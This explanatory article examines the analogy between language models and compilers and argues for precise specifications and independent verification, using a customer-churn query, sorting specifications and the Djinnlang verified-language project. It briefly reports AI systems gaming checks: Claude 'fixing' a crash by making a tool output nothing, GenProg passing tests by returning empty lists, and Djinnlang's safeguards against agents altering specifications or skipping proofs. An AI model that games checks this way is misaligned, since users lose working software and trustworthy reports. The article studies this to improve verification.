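# Using language models as compilers rather than oracles: specifying problems precisely and checking the results

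## What does it mean to use a language model as a compiler rather than an oracle?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude use this ability to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks from written instructions. A coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit files, run commands and tests, and take many steps after a single instruction.

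Some people use a language model as an oracle, accepting its answers without an independent check. Others state exactly what a correct result must satisfy, let the model produce one, and check it. People who recommend this second practice often compare the model to a compiler.

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write in languages such as C++, into another language, usually the machine code that a processor can execute. It must preserve the meaning of the source code as defined by the programming language's semantics, the rules that fix what every expression means. Two runs of a compiler on the same program may produce different instructions, but *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) states that the results must be equivalent in meaning. Programmers therefore seldom look at the machine code.

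In software engineering, a specification defines the conditions a correct result must meet, regardless of how it is produced. For example, "Return the same items in ascending order, with none added and none missing" specifies sorting without prescribing a method. Verification means checking a result against its specification by reading, testing or proof. Validation means checking that the specification describes what the person wants. If a specification defines the wrong quantity to count, a report that counts it accurately passes verification but fails validation.

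The contrast between oracles and compilers relies on the everyday meaning of "oracle", a source that people consult and believe. In software testing, the word has an almost opposite meaning, a check on a program's output. *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* uses it in the testing sense. One of the oracles it suggests counts the instructions that a compiled program executes, so that a coding agent building a compiler can tell whether the compiler's output is any good.

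### A description and a piece of advice

The claim that language models are like compilers often appears alongside the claim that people should use them the way they use compilers. The first is about what models are and the second is about how to work, and neither depends on the other.

Someone can reject the comparison to a compiler and still follow the advice that comes with it. The security firm Trail of Bits objects, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), that earlier moves to higher-level languages never gave up determinism, the property that the same input gives the same output. Whether that makes the comparison wrong is a separate question. Anyone who agrees with the objection has, if anything, more reason to specify the problem carefully and check the results.

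Taken literally, the compiler comparison undercuts the advice to check a model's output, because programmers don't read the machine code that a compiler emits. Some people do work this way with models. In "vibe coding", as it is commonly called, they make software by prompting and judge it mainly by whether it runs, reading little of the code. The case for specifying and checking therefore has to rest on the fact that models make mistakes and choices that a person can catch.

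The advice has three parts:

- The person fixes the problem: what the words mean, which cases count, what form the result should take.
- The model translates that into a result, such as a program, a database query or a proof, and stays free to choose the method.
- Something other than the model's own assurance checks the result. A test, a count by hand, a proof checker (a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows) or a reader who knows the subject would all do. Asking the model whether it is sure would not.

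People who specify a problem carefully don't necessarily check the result. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like code, a document or an interactive tool. In those conversations, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely than in the rest to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that people may have tested the results outside the conversations studied, so the lower rate of checking is suggestive at best.

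### An example: counting lost customers

Suppose a manager at a phone company asks a language model with access to the company's database, "How many customers did we lose last quarter?" The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, runs it and reports 41,200. The manager never sees the query, but thinks the number looks reasonable and puts it on a slide.

To do this, the model had to fill in several things the manager hadn't specified, starting with what counts as a customer. In its annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K*, the American carrier T-Mobile defines a customer as roughly one SIM number on an account that brings in revenue. By that definition, it had 142.4 million customers at the end of 2025. Of these, 116.4 million were on postpaid plans, where people generally pay after receiving service. They shared 34.2 million billing accounts, an average of 3.4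 customers per account. If a family of four on one account leaves, the loss can be counted as four customers or one account. T-Mobile announced that from the first quarter of 2026 it would stop publishing customer totals and concentrate on accounts.

"Lose" is no easier to define. T-Mobile's published churn rate measures customer departures without subtracting arrivals. It leaves out people whose service was restored within a certain period and people who had service only very briefly. Churn among postpaid phone customers averaged 0.93% a month in 2025, or roughly nine million departures over the year. That year, excluding customers from companies it bought, T-Mobile gained 3.3 million more of these customers than it lost. So the answer to "How many did we lose?" is about nine million if "lose" means total departures, and none if it means a net decrease.

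Lost customers are harder for a shop to identify, because they stop coming without cancelling anything. *ChurnNet* (2026), a paper on predicting such losses in retail, lists common cut-offs of 3, 6 or 12 months without a purchase. With a six-month cut-off, nobody who bought something last quarter could count as lost yet. "Last quarter" can also mean a quarter of the calendar year or of the company's financial year.

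A wrong guess about any of these details produces no error message, because the query still runs and returns a number. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four models on requests that left one such choice open, for instance whether to count rows in a table or distinct entities. The models could usually compute either reading when the request spelled it out. When the request left the choice open, they returned both readings in only 15 to 58% of the cases where they could compute both, depending on the model, and mentioned that there was a choice in 38 to 70% of all cases.

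Often only the user has the missing information, and a better query-writer wouldn't find it in the database. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 171 deliberately vague database requests. They kept only requests the model could answer when given every clarification, to rule out failures caused by an inability to write the query. The model got 22.8% right when it answered immediately and 74.3% when it could first explore the database and question a simulated user.

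Now suppose the manager does the deciding first, and writes:

- A customer is a billing account that had paid service on June 30, 2026, and had held it for at least 30 days by then.
- A customer is lost if that service ended between July 1 and September 30, 2026, local time, and did not resume within 30 days.
- Write a query that returns one row per lost account, with the account number and the date service ended.

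Writing the second line makes it clear that the figure can't be final until October 30, which wasn't apparent from the question alone. The third line specifies a list because a list is much easier to check than a total.

After the model writes the query, but before looking at the results, the manager picks twenty accounts and works out from the billing records which of them count as lost. It helps to include awkward cases, such as the family with four phones on one bill, the account that lapsed in August and came back twelve days later, the person who joined in mid-June and left in July, and the one who cancelled late in the evening of September 30. Suppose the manager counts seven lost accounts, but the query returns ten rows for the same twenty accounts. The family appears four times because the query matched accounts to phone lines and returned a row for each line. The manager points this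 out, the model fixes the query, and the two lists now agree account by account. Comparing only the totals would be a weaker check, because if the query wrongly included one account and left out another, the total would still be seven.

The decisions have moved as follows.

| Decision | Bare question | Specified request |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer is | Model | Person |
| What counts as leaving, including lapses and very short service | Model | Person |
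| Which dates the quarter covers | Model | Person |
| Which tables to read and how to combine them | Model | Model, with the hand count as a check |
| Whether the result is right | Nobody | Person, on twenty accounts |

Although the model wrote SQL both times, the two practices differ in who decided what the question meant and whether anyone checked the answer.

The second version has limits too. Checking twenty accounts can't reveal a problem with a kind of account that isn't among them, such as business customers whose records sit in another table. And if the board cares about phone lines, even a flawless count of billing accounts is the wrong number. The second version also takes far more of the manager's time, which may be justified for a figure that goes to investors but not for a passing curiosity.

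Real tools often fall between the two versions. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a system that lets OpenAI's staff ask questions of about 70,000 datasets. One employee complained that many tables look alike, though some include logged-out users and others don't. When a question is unclear, the agent asks for clarification. If nobody replies, it uses a default, for example the last seven or 30 days when the question gives no dates. It shows its assumptions next to the answer and links to the underlying results so readers can check them. The engineers also test the agent much as the manager tested the query. They write correct "golden" queries by hand for important questions, then compare the results with those from the agent's queries.

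### Where the comparison came from

Long before language models, people wanted to tell a machine what result they needed and let it work out how to produce it. In 1961 Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler could work from a description of the machine's state before and after a routine. These descriptions are close to what programmers now call a precondition (what must be true of the input) and a postcondition (what must be true of the output). *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026), which revisits Simon's program, notes that this part of it had exactly two operators, and finds no direct technical line from it to today's coding assistants.

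The current version of the idea goes back to January 24, 2023, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted, "The hottest new programming language is English." He didn't mention compilers or checking in the post. A few weeks later, Karpathy (2023) listed some of the work that had inspired it, beginning with the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed that people could "program" a model by putting examples of inputs and outputs in the prompt. When he developed the idea in a 2025 talk, he described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English (Conffab, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2025).

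Vivek Haldar's undated post *LLMs are compilers*, which quotes Karpathy's remark, argues that a model translates English into a high-level language just as a compiler translates a high-level language into machine code. Part of his evidence was a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot on introductory programming problems. Copilot solved half of them from the problem description alone, and 60% of the rest after someone reworded the description, for a total of about 80%. Haldar expected models to become as reliable as compilers sooner or later, and pointed out that programmers today never have to debug machine-level code. His forecast leaves little room for checking the results. In a follow-up, *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, he took up the objection that models are probabilistic and sometimes wrong. He described another paper's proposal to return error messages to the model so that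 it corrects the code, and to use failed tests to improve the prompt.

Aman Madaan's *LLMs Are Stochastic Compilers*, a tutorial posted on April 1, 2023, uses "compiler" in a different sense. In its opening example, the prompt asks for the sum of 4 and 6, and the model outputs 10. The "compiled" program is the sequence of operations inside the processor, so the person receives an answer but no code to read or test. In this sense, using a model as an oracle is also a kind of compiling. Madaan called the analogy imprecise and warned that models are not deterministic, that they fail, and that people may have to try several wordings. He also showed an alternative closer to Haldar's meaning, in which the model answers a word problem by writing a short Python program that the person can run.

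Later work made checking part of the comparison to a compiler. According to *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler*, a model alone breaks a compiler's basic contract, because the same prompt can produce different programs and nothing guarantees that any of them does what the person meant. If each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, for instance that no account balance ever goes negative, the post counts the combination as a compiler. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language that follows this pattern. The programmer writes a formal specification, ordinary software turns it into a program with gaps, and the model fills the gaps with code and proofs. A verifier must accept the code and proofs before anything reaches the final compiler.

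## Where does the comparison with a compiler hold, and where does it fail?

The case for the comparison rests on the history of programming languages. Until the mid-1950s, most programmers wrote machine instructions by hand and kept track of memory addresses themselves. They wrote in binary or in assembly, a more readable notation for the same instructions. Then IBM released Fortran, whose compiler turned formulas into machine code. According to Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, about 50 Fortran statements could replace 1,000 assembly instructions.

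Programmers who used compilers gave up control over which instructions the processor would execute and where in memory each value would sit. Many objected that compiled code was slower and that they couldn't trust code they hadn't written themselves. But by 1958, according to a survey that Haldar cites, the Fortran compiler was producing over half the code that ran on IBM's computers. Later languages automated more decisions. In Java or Python, for instance, a garbage collector determines when to free memory that the program has stopped using.

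Describing a program in English would be another step in the same direction, since the person no longer writes the code. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a reply to critics, Haldar says he meant only that models, like compilers, let people express themselves at a higher level, not that they resemble compilers in every other way.

The history of compilers shows that losing control over details is not in itself a reason to refuse a tool, but in return programmers got compilers they could rely on. Loukides (2024) recalls in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* that early compilers had bugs, that each vendor's version had its own quirks, and that assembly remained the "court of last resort" when a program went wrong. Language standards arose because programs needed to behave the same way on every machine, and very few programmers now have to read assembly. Critics of the comparison doubt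 that people who let a language model write their code get anything similar.

### Does it matter that models are not deterministic?

Trail of Bits objects that the same prompt, run twice, will probably produce different code. In *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, the programmer Martin Fowler writes that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but he can't store a prompt and expect the same behavior each time.

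The variation comes mostly from deliberate randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same text.

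Unlike a typical compiler, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On the lab's server, the order depended on how many other requests the machine was handling. After the lab rewrote the routines to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

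This repeatability makes the model slower. In one of the lab's tests, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS's software can also repeat outputs above temperature zero by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

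Whoever runs a model can make it deterministic, with some trade-offs, but most users can't. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 13 current models, only two of which ran at temperature zero. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Google's and DeepSeek's interfaces ignored the temperature setting for the models in the comparison.

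Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that making language models deterministic would not help their users. If a compiler assigned values at random to registers, the processor's small internal storage slots, each compilation would produce different machine code. The program would still do what its source code specifies, so the compiler would be as useful as before. A model made deterministic by setting its temperature to zero would repeat its mistakes, and programmers would still have to review its code.

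In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) repeatedly asked models, at temperature zero, to write a priority queue (a data structure that always returns the most urgent item) in the language Rust. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different versions in ten runs, and every version passed all 28 tests. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different versions in 50 runs, and only 31 compiled and passed. Both models' code varied, but only Mistral's was unreliable, so the number of versions is a poor guide to how many of them work. This was a single task, though, and passing 28 tests doesn't prove that the six Claude versions behave identically on every input.

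Haldar answers the objection by arguing that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Programmers already manage unpredictable timing from sources such as garbage collectors and threads (parts of a program that run at the same time, in no fixed order). Haldar thinks they can manage models too, with detailed specifications, tests and feedback.

He is right about engineering, but his examples depend on a record of what the right result looks like, and a prompt has no such record until somebody writes one. A network that loses data can still deliver a file reliably because the receiving computer can compare what arrived with a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, and request the file again if they don't match. For garbage collectors and threads, the language definition provides the record.

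Part of the objection still holds. As Loukides points out, temperature zero helps only while the prompt and the model stay the same, and neither does for long. People revise their prompts to fix problems, and companies replace their models. Either change can produce a completely different program, which someone then has to understand and debug from the beginning. A programmer who edits one line of source code and recompiles doesn't have this problem, because the other lines keep their meaning. It is therefore safer to keep the generated code and edit it than to keep only the prompt and regenerate everything.

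### What a language definition promises

According to Vando, programmers review a model's code but not a compiler's output because programming languages have semantics and prompts don't. The 892-page Java Language Specification defines what Java programs do. If a program behaves differently, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. No document defines what a program generated from the prompt "build me a booking page" must do, so if the page is wrong, there may be nothing in the model to fix.

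Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, notes that all the major compilers have bugs too, and that very few people use a compiler with a proof of correctness. Such a proof does help. CSmith, a tool that tests C compilers, found many bugs in the optimizers of other C compilers but none in CompCert's formally verified optimizer.

Eline thinks people trust ordinary compilers because communities maintain them. When someone reports a bug, the maintainers can find and correct the faulty lines, and they add a regression test that will fail if the bug returns. Nobody can fix a language model this way, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, set in training. Researchers are trying to work out which weights cause which behavior, but Eline wrote in February 2026 that they had not yet succeeded.

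Jacopin found an example of what can happen without such maintenance. He asked models to write Python code and to keep the short tests he supplied in its documentation. Claude 3 Haiku kept all the tests. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, deleted all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A model's developer can run regression tests too, but a failed test can't be traced to a line of code that someone can correct.

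Even a good language definition leaves things out. Code that handles passwords or secret keys should take the same time for every input, because otherwise an attacker can learn about the secret by timing the program. Most languages give programmers no way to require this, and Trail of Bits says that until very recently there was no good way to make a compiler preserve it. Cryptographers at least know to worry about timing, because the definition of C covers a program's results but not how long it takes to run. Someone who writes a prompt has no comparable way to look up what the model's output isn't guaranteed to do.

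In December 2025, Trail of Bits tested a case in which the input does have semantics. The firm asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three wrote `n + 1`. C doesn't define what happens when a signed integer exceeds its maximum value, whereas a Python integer keeps growing. Trail of Bits concludes that the translation changed the function's meaning and that none of the models detected this.

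That criticism seems too harsh. C allows any result in the undefined case, including a bigger integer, so the translation follows the rules of C. It would cause harm only if other code relied on how a particular compiler handled overflow, and nothing in the function records whether any did. Trail of Bits itself says that an exact translation is impossible without knowing what the original programmer expected, and even a perfect translator would have lacked that information.

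The comparison with a compiler holds best when a model translates existing code, because the old program shows what the new one should do and people can run both on the same inputs. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of how researchers combine models and compilers, describes the usual arrangement, in which software splits a large program into pieces and the model translates each one. If a piece fails its check, the software sends it back to the model for repair, along with the error messages. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, considers this kind of work increasingly a job for AI. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he reached that view while reviewing a C compiler that a group of Claude agents had written.

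It is also easy to tell when a model is bad at translating code, because the source language already defines what each program means. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a compiler's whole job, from source code to assembly, and found low success rates.

### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

If the trouble is that prompts lack semantics, one solution is to stop using ordinary language. Dijkstra (1979) argued for this in *On the foolishness of “natural language programming”*, decades before anyone could program in ordinary language. People who wanted to instruct computers in their native language hoped to move work from the person to the machine. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communication is work too, and the wrong interface can create more work for both the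 person and the machine.

Dijkstra wrote that formal notation is a privilege rather than a burden, because its few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense. Ordinary language feels natural, he argued, because people can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also valued error messages, since a mistake that stops the program is better than one that produces a wrong answer. The manager's question about lost customers in the previous section would have worried him on both counts, because it sounded clear and the query ran without an error.

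Dijkstra also suspected that machines that take instructions in English would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built them, so his argument now depends on how hard they are to use. Citing the history of mathematics, he argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that "the modern civilized world" could emerge only thanks to the formal symbols of people like Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Yet mathematicians still write most proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols, and use notation where words might mislead. A request to a language model can work the same way. The manager's improved request was in plain English but gave exact dates, defined a customer and listed the columns of the result.

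Vando is skeptical of going further. He says a prompt language with full semantics would look like a programming language, and people would be back to writing code by hand. *I still care about the code* (2025), from a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, contains a similar warning that whatever makes models predictable may also remove what makes them valuable. This is a good argument against making every request fully formal, but a much weaker one against being exact about the two or three points where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems.

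### A request that many programs satisfy

Even if a model never made a mistake, and every program it wrote did exactly what the request said, the person asking would be unhappy with many of the programs it could write. For example, a request for a note-taking app doesn't specify whether the app should keep notes on one device or copy them to several. If someone edits the same note on a phone and a laptop while both are offline, the app could keep the later version, keep both or ask. Deleting a folder could delete the notes inside it or move them elsewhere. Anyone who picks up the laptop might or might not be able to read everything. All of these programs are note-taking apps, so none of them is a mistake.

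This objection would still apply if models became as reliable as Haldar predicts. It also identifies a new kind of loss of control. A model given a one-line request determines what the program does, whereas a garbage collector only determines when to free memory, which does not change the program's results.

Small requests leave choices open too. Trail of Bits gives the example "add error handling to this function", which could mean checking the inputs, catching errors as they occur, returning error codes or writing to a log. The firm also describes a case in which a very incomplete goal caused trouble. Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied source code, crashed while a developer was using it, and he asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but also stopped the tool from producing any output. The actual cause was a pair of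 files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac couldn't tell apart. Claude's diagnosis was wrong, but the goal was also at fault, because a program can avoid crashing without doing anything useful. The tool's existing tests, which described what it was supposed to find, failed at once.

A human developer who starts building from a vague requirement soon runs into the open choices, and has to ask about them or at least think about them. A model can turn the same requirement into working software within minutes, and the person who asked for it may never learn that there was anything to decide. One programmer has argued that people therefore need a "will to specify", the habit of making the important choices even though a program will appear without them. Specifying is hard and people are lazy, so they are tempted to accept every change the model makes, send one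 more prompt, and slowly end up with software they don't understand. The will to specify is different from the skill of writing specifications, since many people who could say in one sentence what should happen to conflicting edits still don't do it.

Laziness is only one reason for vague requests. Joshi and Fowler (2025) argue in *Conversation* that a first specification is at best a hypothesis, because programmers discover what a system's parts should be and what to call them while working on the code. Someone who has only kept notes on paper, for example, may not realize that two versions of a note can conflict. Early on, Joshi recommends using a model to try out alternatives in small steps while people make the main design decisions. Once the project has a settled vocabulary, so that "customer" means the same thing everywhere, the model no longer has to guess what terms mean, and writing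 the remaining code becomes more mechanical. If they are right, a model is more like a compiler late in a project than at the start.

These two positions are compatible. A person who can't specify everything in advance can still look at each new version, find the choices in it and write down which ones to keep. The danger is going from version to version without doing that.

### What a verifier adds

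*(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* proposes that the model supply a proof with every program, for a verifier to check. The post's example is a service that transfers money between accounts. The proof would have to show that no balance goes negative, even when several transfers happen at once or a machine fails.

With a verifier, it hardly matters whether the model is deterministic. It can produce a different program every time, as long as each one passes. The lack of semantics also stops being a problem if the specification is in a formal language. But the post leaves open whether people would write specifications in mathematics or in ordinary language. A verifier can check only formal statements, so someone or something would first have to translate a specification written in English, and the proof doesn't cover that translation.

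A proof also establishes only what the specification states. If the specification says only that no balance may go negative, a service can satisfy it by refusing every transfer, or by taking money out of one account without putting it into the other. To exclude these services, the person has to add that a valid transfer must go through and that the total must stay the same. Many different programs can satisfy an incomplete formal specification, as with the note-taking apps. *Djinnlang* goes furthest in preventing this, by rejecting any specification of a function that would allow two different outputs for the same input.

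A verifier therefore makes the comparison with a compiler much more accurate, but mostly because the person now has something like source code to write. Vando worries that combining a language model with a verifier would produce a slow and expensive compiler that sometimes fails. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a bank but not for a page that takes restaurant bookings.

### What is left for the user to do

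Without a verifier, the user of a language model has to do some of the work that language designers and compiler maintainers do for everyone else. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and their operators could make them deterministic, but the user would still have to decide what should happen to conflicting notes. The user also has to check whether the program does what it should, since no standard guarantees it. Eline's account of compilers suggests making this work last by writing a test whenever something goes wrong and rerunning it after every change to the code, the prompt or the model.

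How far to take this depends on how much damage an error could do, how likely one is, and how likely someone is to notice it. *I still care about the code* suggests that programmers imagine being on call for the application, woken at night if it fails, and ask themselves whether they would still release 1,000 or 5,000 lines of changes they hadn't read. The author wants to at least keep close track of the test code.

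## When is a specification precise enough?

Sorting a list of numbers is easy to specify wrongly, even though nearly everyone knows what it means. Suppose the specification is "the output is in ascending order". An empty list counts as ascending because it has no two numbers in the wrong order, so a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies the specification.

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), researchers gave GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolving their code, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repaired" version returned an empty list every time. A test in *The Specification Spectrum*, an article on reducing what models have to guess, leaves the same gap. It runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks that no number is larger than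 the one after it, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. That function would fail the article's simpler test, which requires [1, 3, 2] to become [1, 2, 3].

A precondition specifies which inputs a program has to handle, and a postcondition specifies which outputs are acceptable for each of them. The postcondition "in ascending order" constrains only the output, so a program can satisfy it by always returning the empty list. To exclude that, the postcondition has to relate the output to the input, for example by requiring a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as before. Requiring only "the same numbers" would let a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

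If a list of integers must be sorted, requiring the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input leaves exactly one answer. The smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. Swapping two equal integers doesn't change the list.

When records tie in a sort, people can see which one comes first. If a company sorts its customers by city, and Ahmed and Baker both live in Leeds, either order satisfies the specification. Adding a rule for ties leaves only one correct order. Customers in the same city could keep their input order, or be sorted by account number if no two customers share one.

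Sorting needs no precondition, because a program can sort any list of integers, even an empty one. Finding the largest number does need one, because an empty list has no largest number. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example of a specification for this task with mistakes in both the postcondition and the precondition. The postcondition accepts any large enough number, even one that isn't in the list. The precondition excludes empty lists, although the program has a defined result for them.

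### Exactly one answer

*Djinnlang* turns "leaves exactly one answer" into two conditions that a verifier can check. Write pre(x) for "the input x satisfies the precondition" and q(x, o) for "the output o satisfies the postcondition for x". The conditions are:

- Unambiguity: ∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂
- Existence: ∀x: pre(x) ⟹ ∃o: q(x, o)

In words, every valid input has exactly one output that satisfies the specification.

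The paper's example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is greater than it. Suppose *a* and *b* both qualify as results for the same list. Since *a* is in the list and nothing in the list is greater than *b*, *a* is at most *b*. By the same reasoning *b* is at most *a*, so they are equal and the specification is unambiguous. A result always exists because every non-empty list of integers has a largest element. If the postcondition didn't require the result to be in the list, the specification would be ambiguous, as it is in the *SpecRL* example. Without the precondition, the list could be empty, and then no result would satisfy the postcondition.

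A self-contradictory specification automatically meets the unambiguity condition, because no output satisfies it, so no two different outputs can. The existence condition is therefore also needed to rule out such specifications.

Many specifications that look complete are ambiguous by this standard. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which had already proved that each program met its specification. To show that a specification allowed only one output, the researchers had Dafny prove from the specification alone that two runs on the same input must give the same output. To show that it allowed several, they looked for a second program that Dafny also verified against the specification but that gave a different output for some input. They found 587 specifications that allowed exactly one output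 and 3,323 that allowed more.

The totals exaggerate the problem, because most of the programs come from a benchmark whose makers asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification of each task. But even among 359 specifications that the benchmark listed as strong, each from a file with a single program, 252 allowed more than one output. Another supposedly strong specification describes a function that counts the rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 passes the same verification.

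Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification, rated as strong by expert reviewers, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and none to appear twice in the result. An empty list meets these requirements because the specification doesn't require every element found in both lists to appear in the result.

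Larger systems have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Other researchers disabled the code that keeps IronFleet from carrying out the same request twice, and the system still passed verification because its specification did not require each request to take effect only once.

### A language model inside a compiler

Simon Henniger, Stephen Chong and Nada Amin of Harvard designed *Djinnlang* around the two conditions. It works in four steps:

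1. A person writes the specification, alone or with a model's help. It consists of constraints on the result, with no code for computing it.
2. A translator, which is ordinary software with no model in it, converts the specification into Dafny. It also produces a list of obligations, each with a blank to fill in. For every function, somebody has to prove unambiguity and existence, write the code, and prove that the code's output satisfies the specification.
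3. A coding agent fills in the blanks.
4. Dafny's verifier checks the code and proofs. If it rejects them, the agent reads the error messages and tries again. If it accepts them, Dafny's compiler turns the code into a program.

The software guards against an agent that changes the specification to fit its answer. It translates the specification again before each check, so any changes the agent made to the earlier translation have no effect. It also searches the agent's work for commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof, and checks that the text of every obligation is unchanged.

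Not every phrase in a Djinnlang specification has to be unambiguous. A programmer can define "is a rearrangement of", which relates one list to many others, and use it to specify sorting, where the order requirement removes the ambiguity. One test program solves Sudoku puzzles, which may have several solutions or none. Its specification needs a rule for ties, so between any two solutions it selects the one with the smaller digit in the first cell where they differ.

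The other two test programs were a compressor that must always find the encoding with the fewest pieces, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Language models had written all three specifications, and the designers checked them carefully. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Fable 5.1) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-6 Astra), then worked on them independently. Both met all 256 obligations in a single run, though they often had to correct work that the verifier rejected.

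Djinnlang's translator is itself specified in Djinnlang, and GPT-6 Astra met 2,106 obligations from that specification. The work took several days and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices. While the designers were drafting the specification, four obligations proved impossible to meet, each because of a mistake in the draft.

The table gives the number of lines in each specification and in the first version of each program that passed.

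| Program | Specification | GPT-6 Astra: code | GPT-6 Astra: proofs | Claude Fable 5.1: code | Claude Fable 5.1: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 348 | 303 | 929 |
| Compressor | 81 | 72 | 206 | 448 | 2,339 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 187 | 395 | 257 | 655 |
| Djinnlang's translator | 4,088 | 4,715 | 31,823 | – | – |

After a program passed, the designers asked the agent for one round of changes to make it faster, under the same obligations. Codex finished all three programs, including that round, in 33 minutes at an estimated cost of $47. Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026, including $666 for the speed changes. The dollar figures are only roughly comparable, because Codex's logs omit a type of charge that made up most of Claude's bill.

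The extra time produced much faster programs. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's final solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.84, about 370 times as long. The gap was smallest for the interpreter, where Claude's version was nine to ten times faster on two of the three workloads and 110 times faster on the third. GPT-6 Astra's first versions were worse. Its Sudoku solver hadn't finished after 15 minutes, and its compressor crashed almost immediately because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track unfinished function calls.

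All of these programs had passed verification, including the one that crashed, because the specification fixed what each program must output but set no limits on time or memory. The lack of limits can be a security problem as well as a nuisance, for example if an attacker looks for inputs that a program handles very slowly. The designers want to let programmers specify limits on running time in a later version. For now, a Djinnlang specification can allow exactly one correct output for every input and still not be precise enough to rule out programs that are too slow to be useful.

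### Is a precise specification just code?

Gabriella Gonzalez argues in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code, or something very like it. Gonzalez is responding to people who expect to save work by writing specifications because they assume that a specification is simpler than the program. A character in a comic strip popular with programmers makes the same point, joking that a specification precise enough to replace coders is already called "code", as described in Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026).

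The main example is Symphony, OpenAI's software for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification with it and invited people to have an agent build Symphony from it in any programming language. The specification lists the fields of data records, gives the formula for the delay before retrying a failed task, and contains whole algorithms. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository.

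This trial supports the complaint about reliability better than the claim about length. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, which would be a considerable saving if it worked. Gonzalez expects that fixing it would make it longer and longer, but a single failed attempt doesn't show whether the specification left something out or Claude misread it. The post also mentions YAML, a configuration file format with an extremely detailed specification and a set of official tests. Most programs that read YAML still don't follow the specification completely, so a longer one wouldn't help.

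Djinnlang allows a better test of the claim about length, because the verifier has confirmed that its specifications fully determine the output. Gonzalez is right when the specifications are compared with GPT-6 Astra's first versions of the programs. The three specifications total 317 lines and the three programs 335, and the compressor's specification is longer than its code. The translator's specification is 13% shorter than its code, although its designers repeated themselves on purpose. Writing specifications instead of code would therefore not save most of the work.

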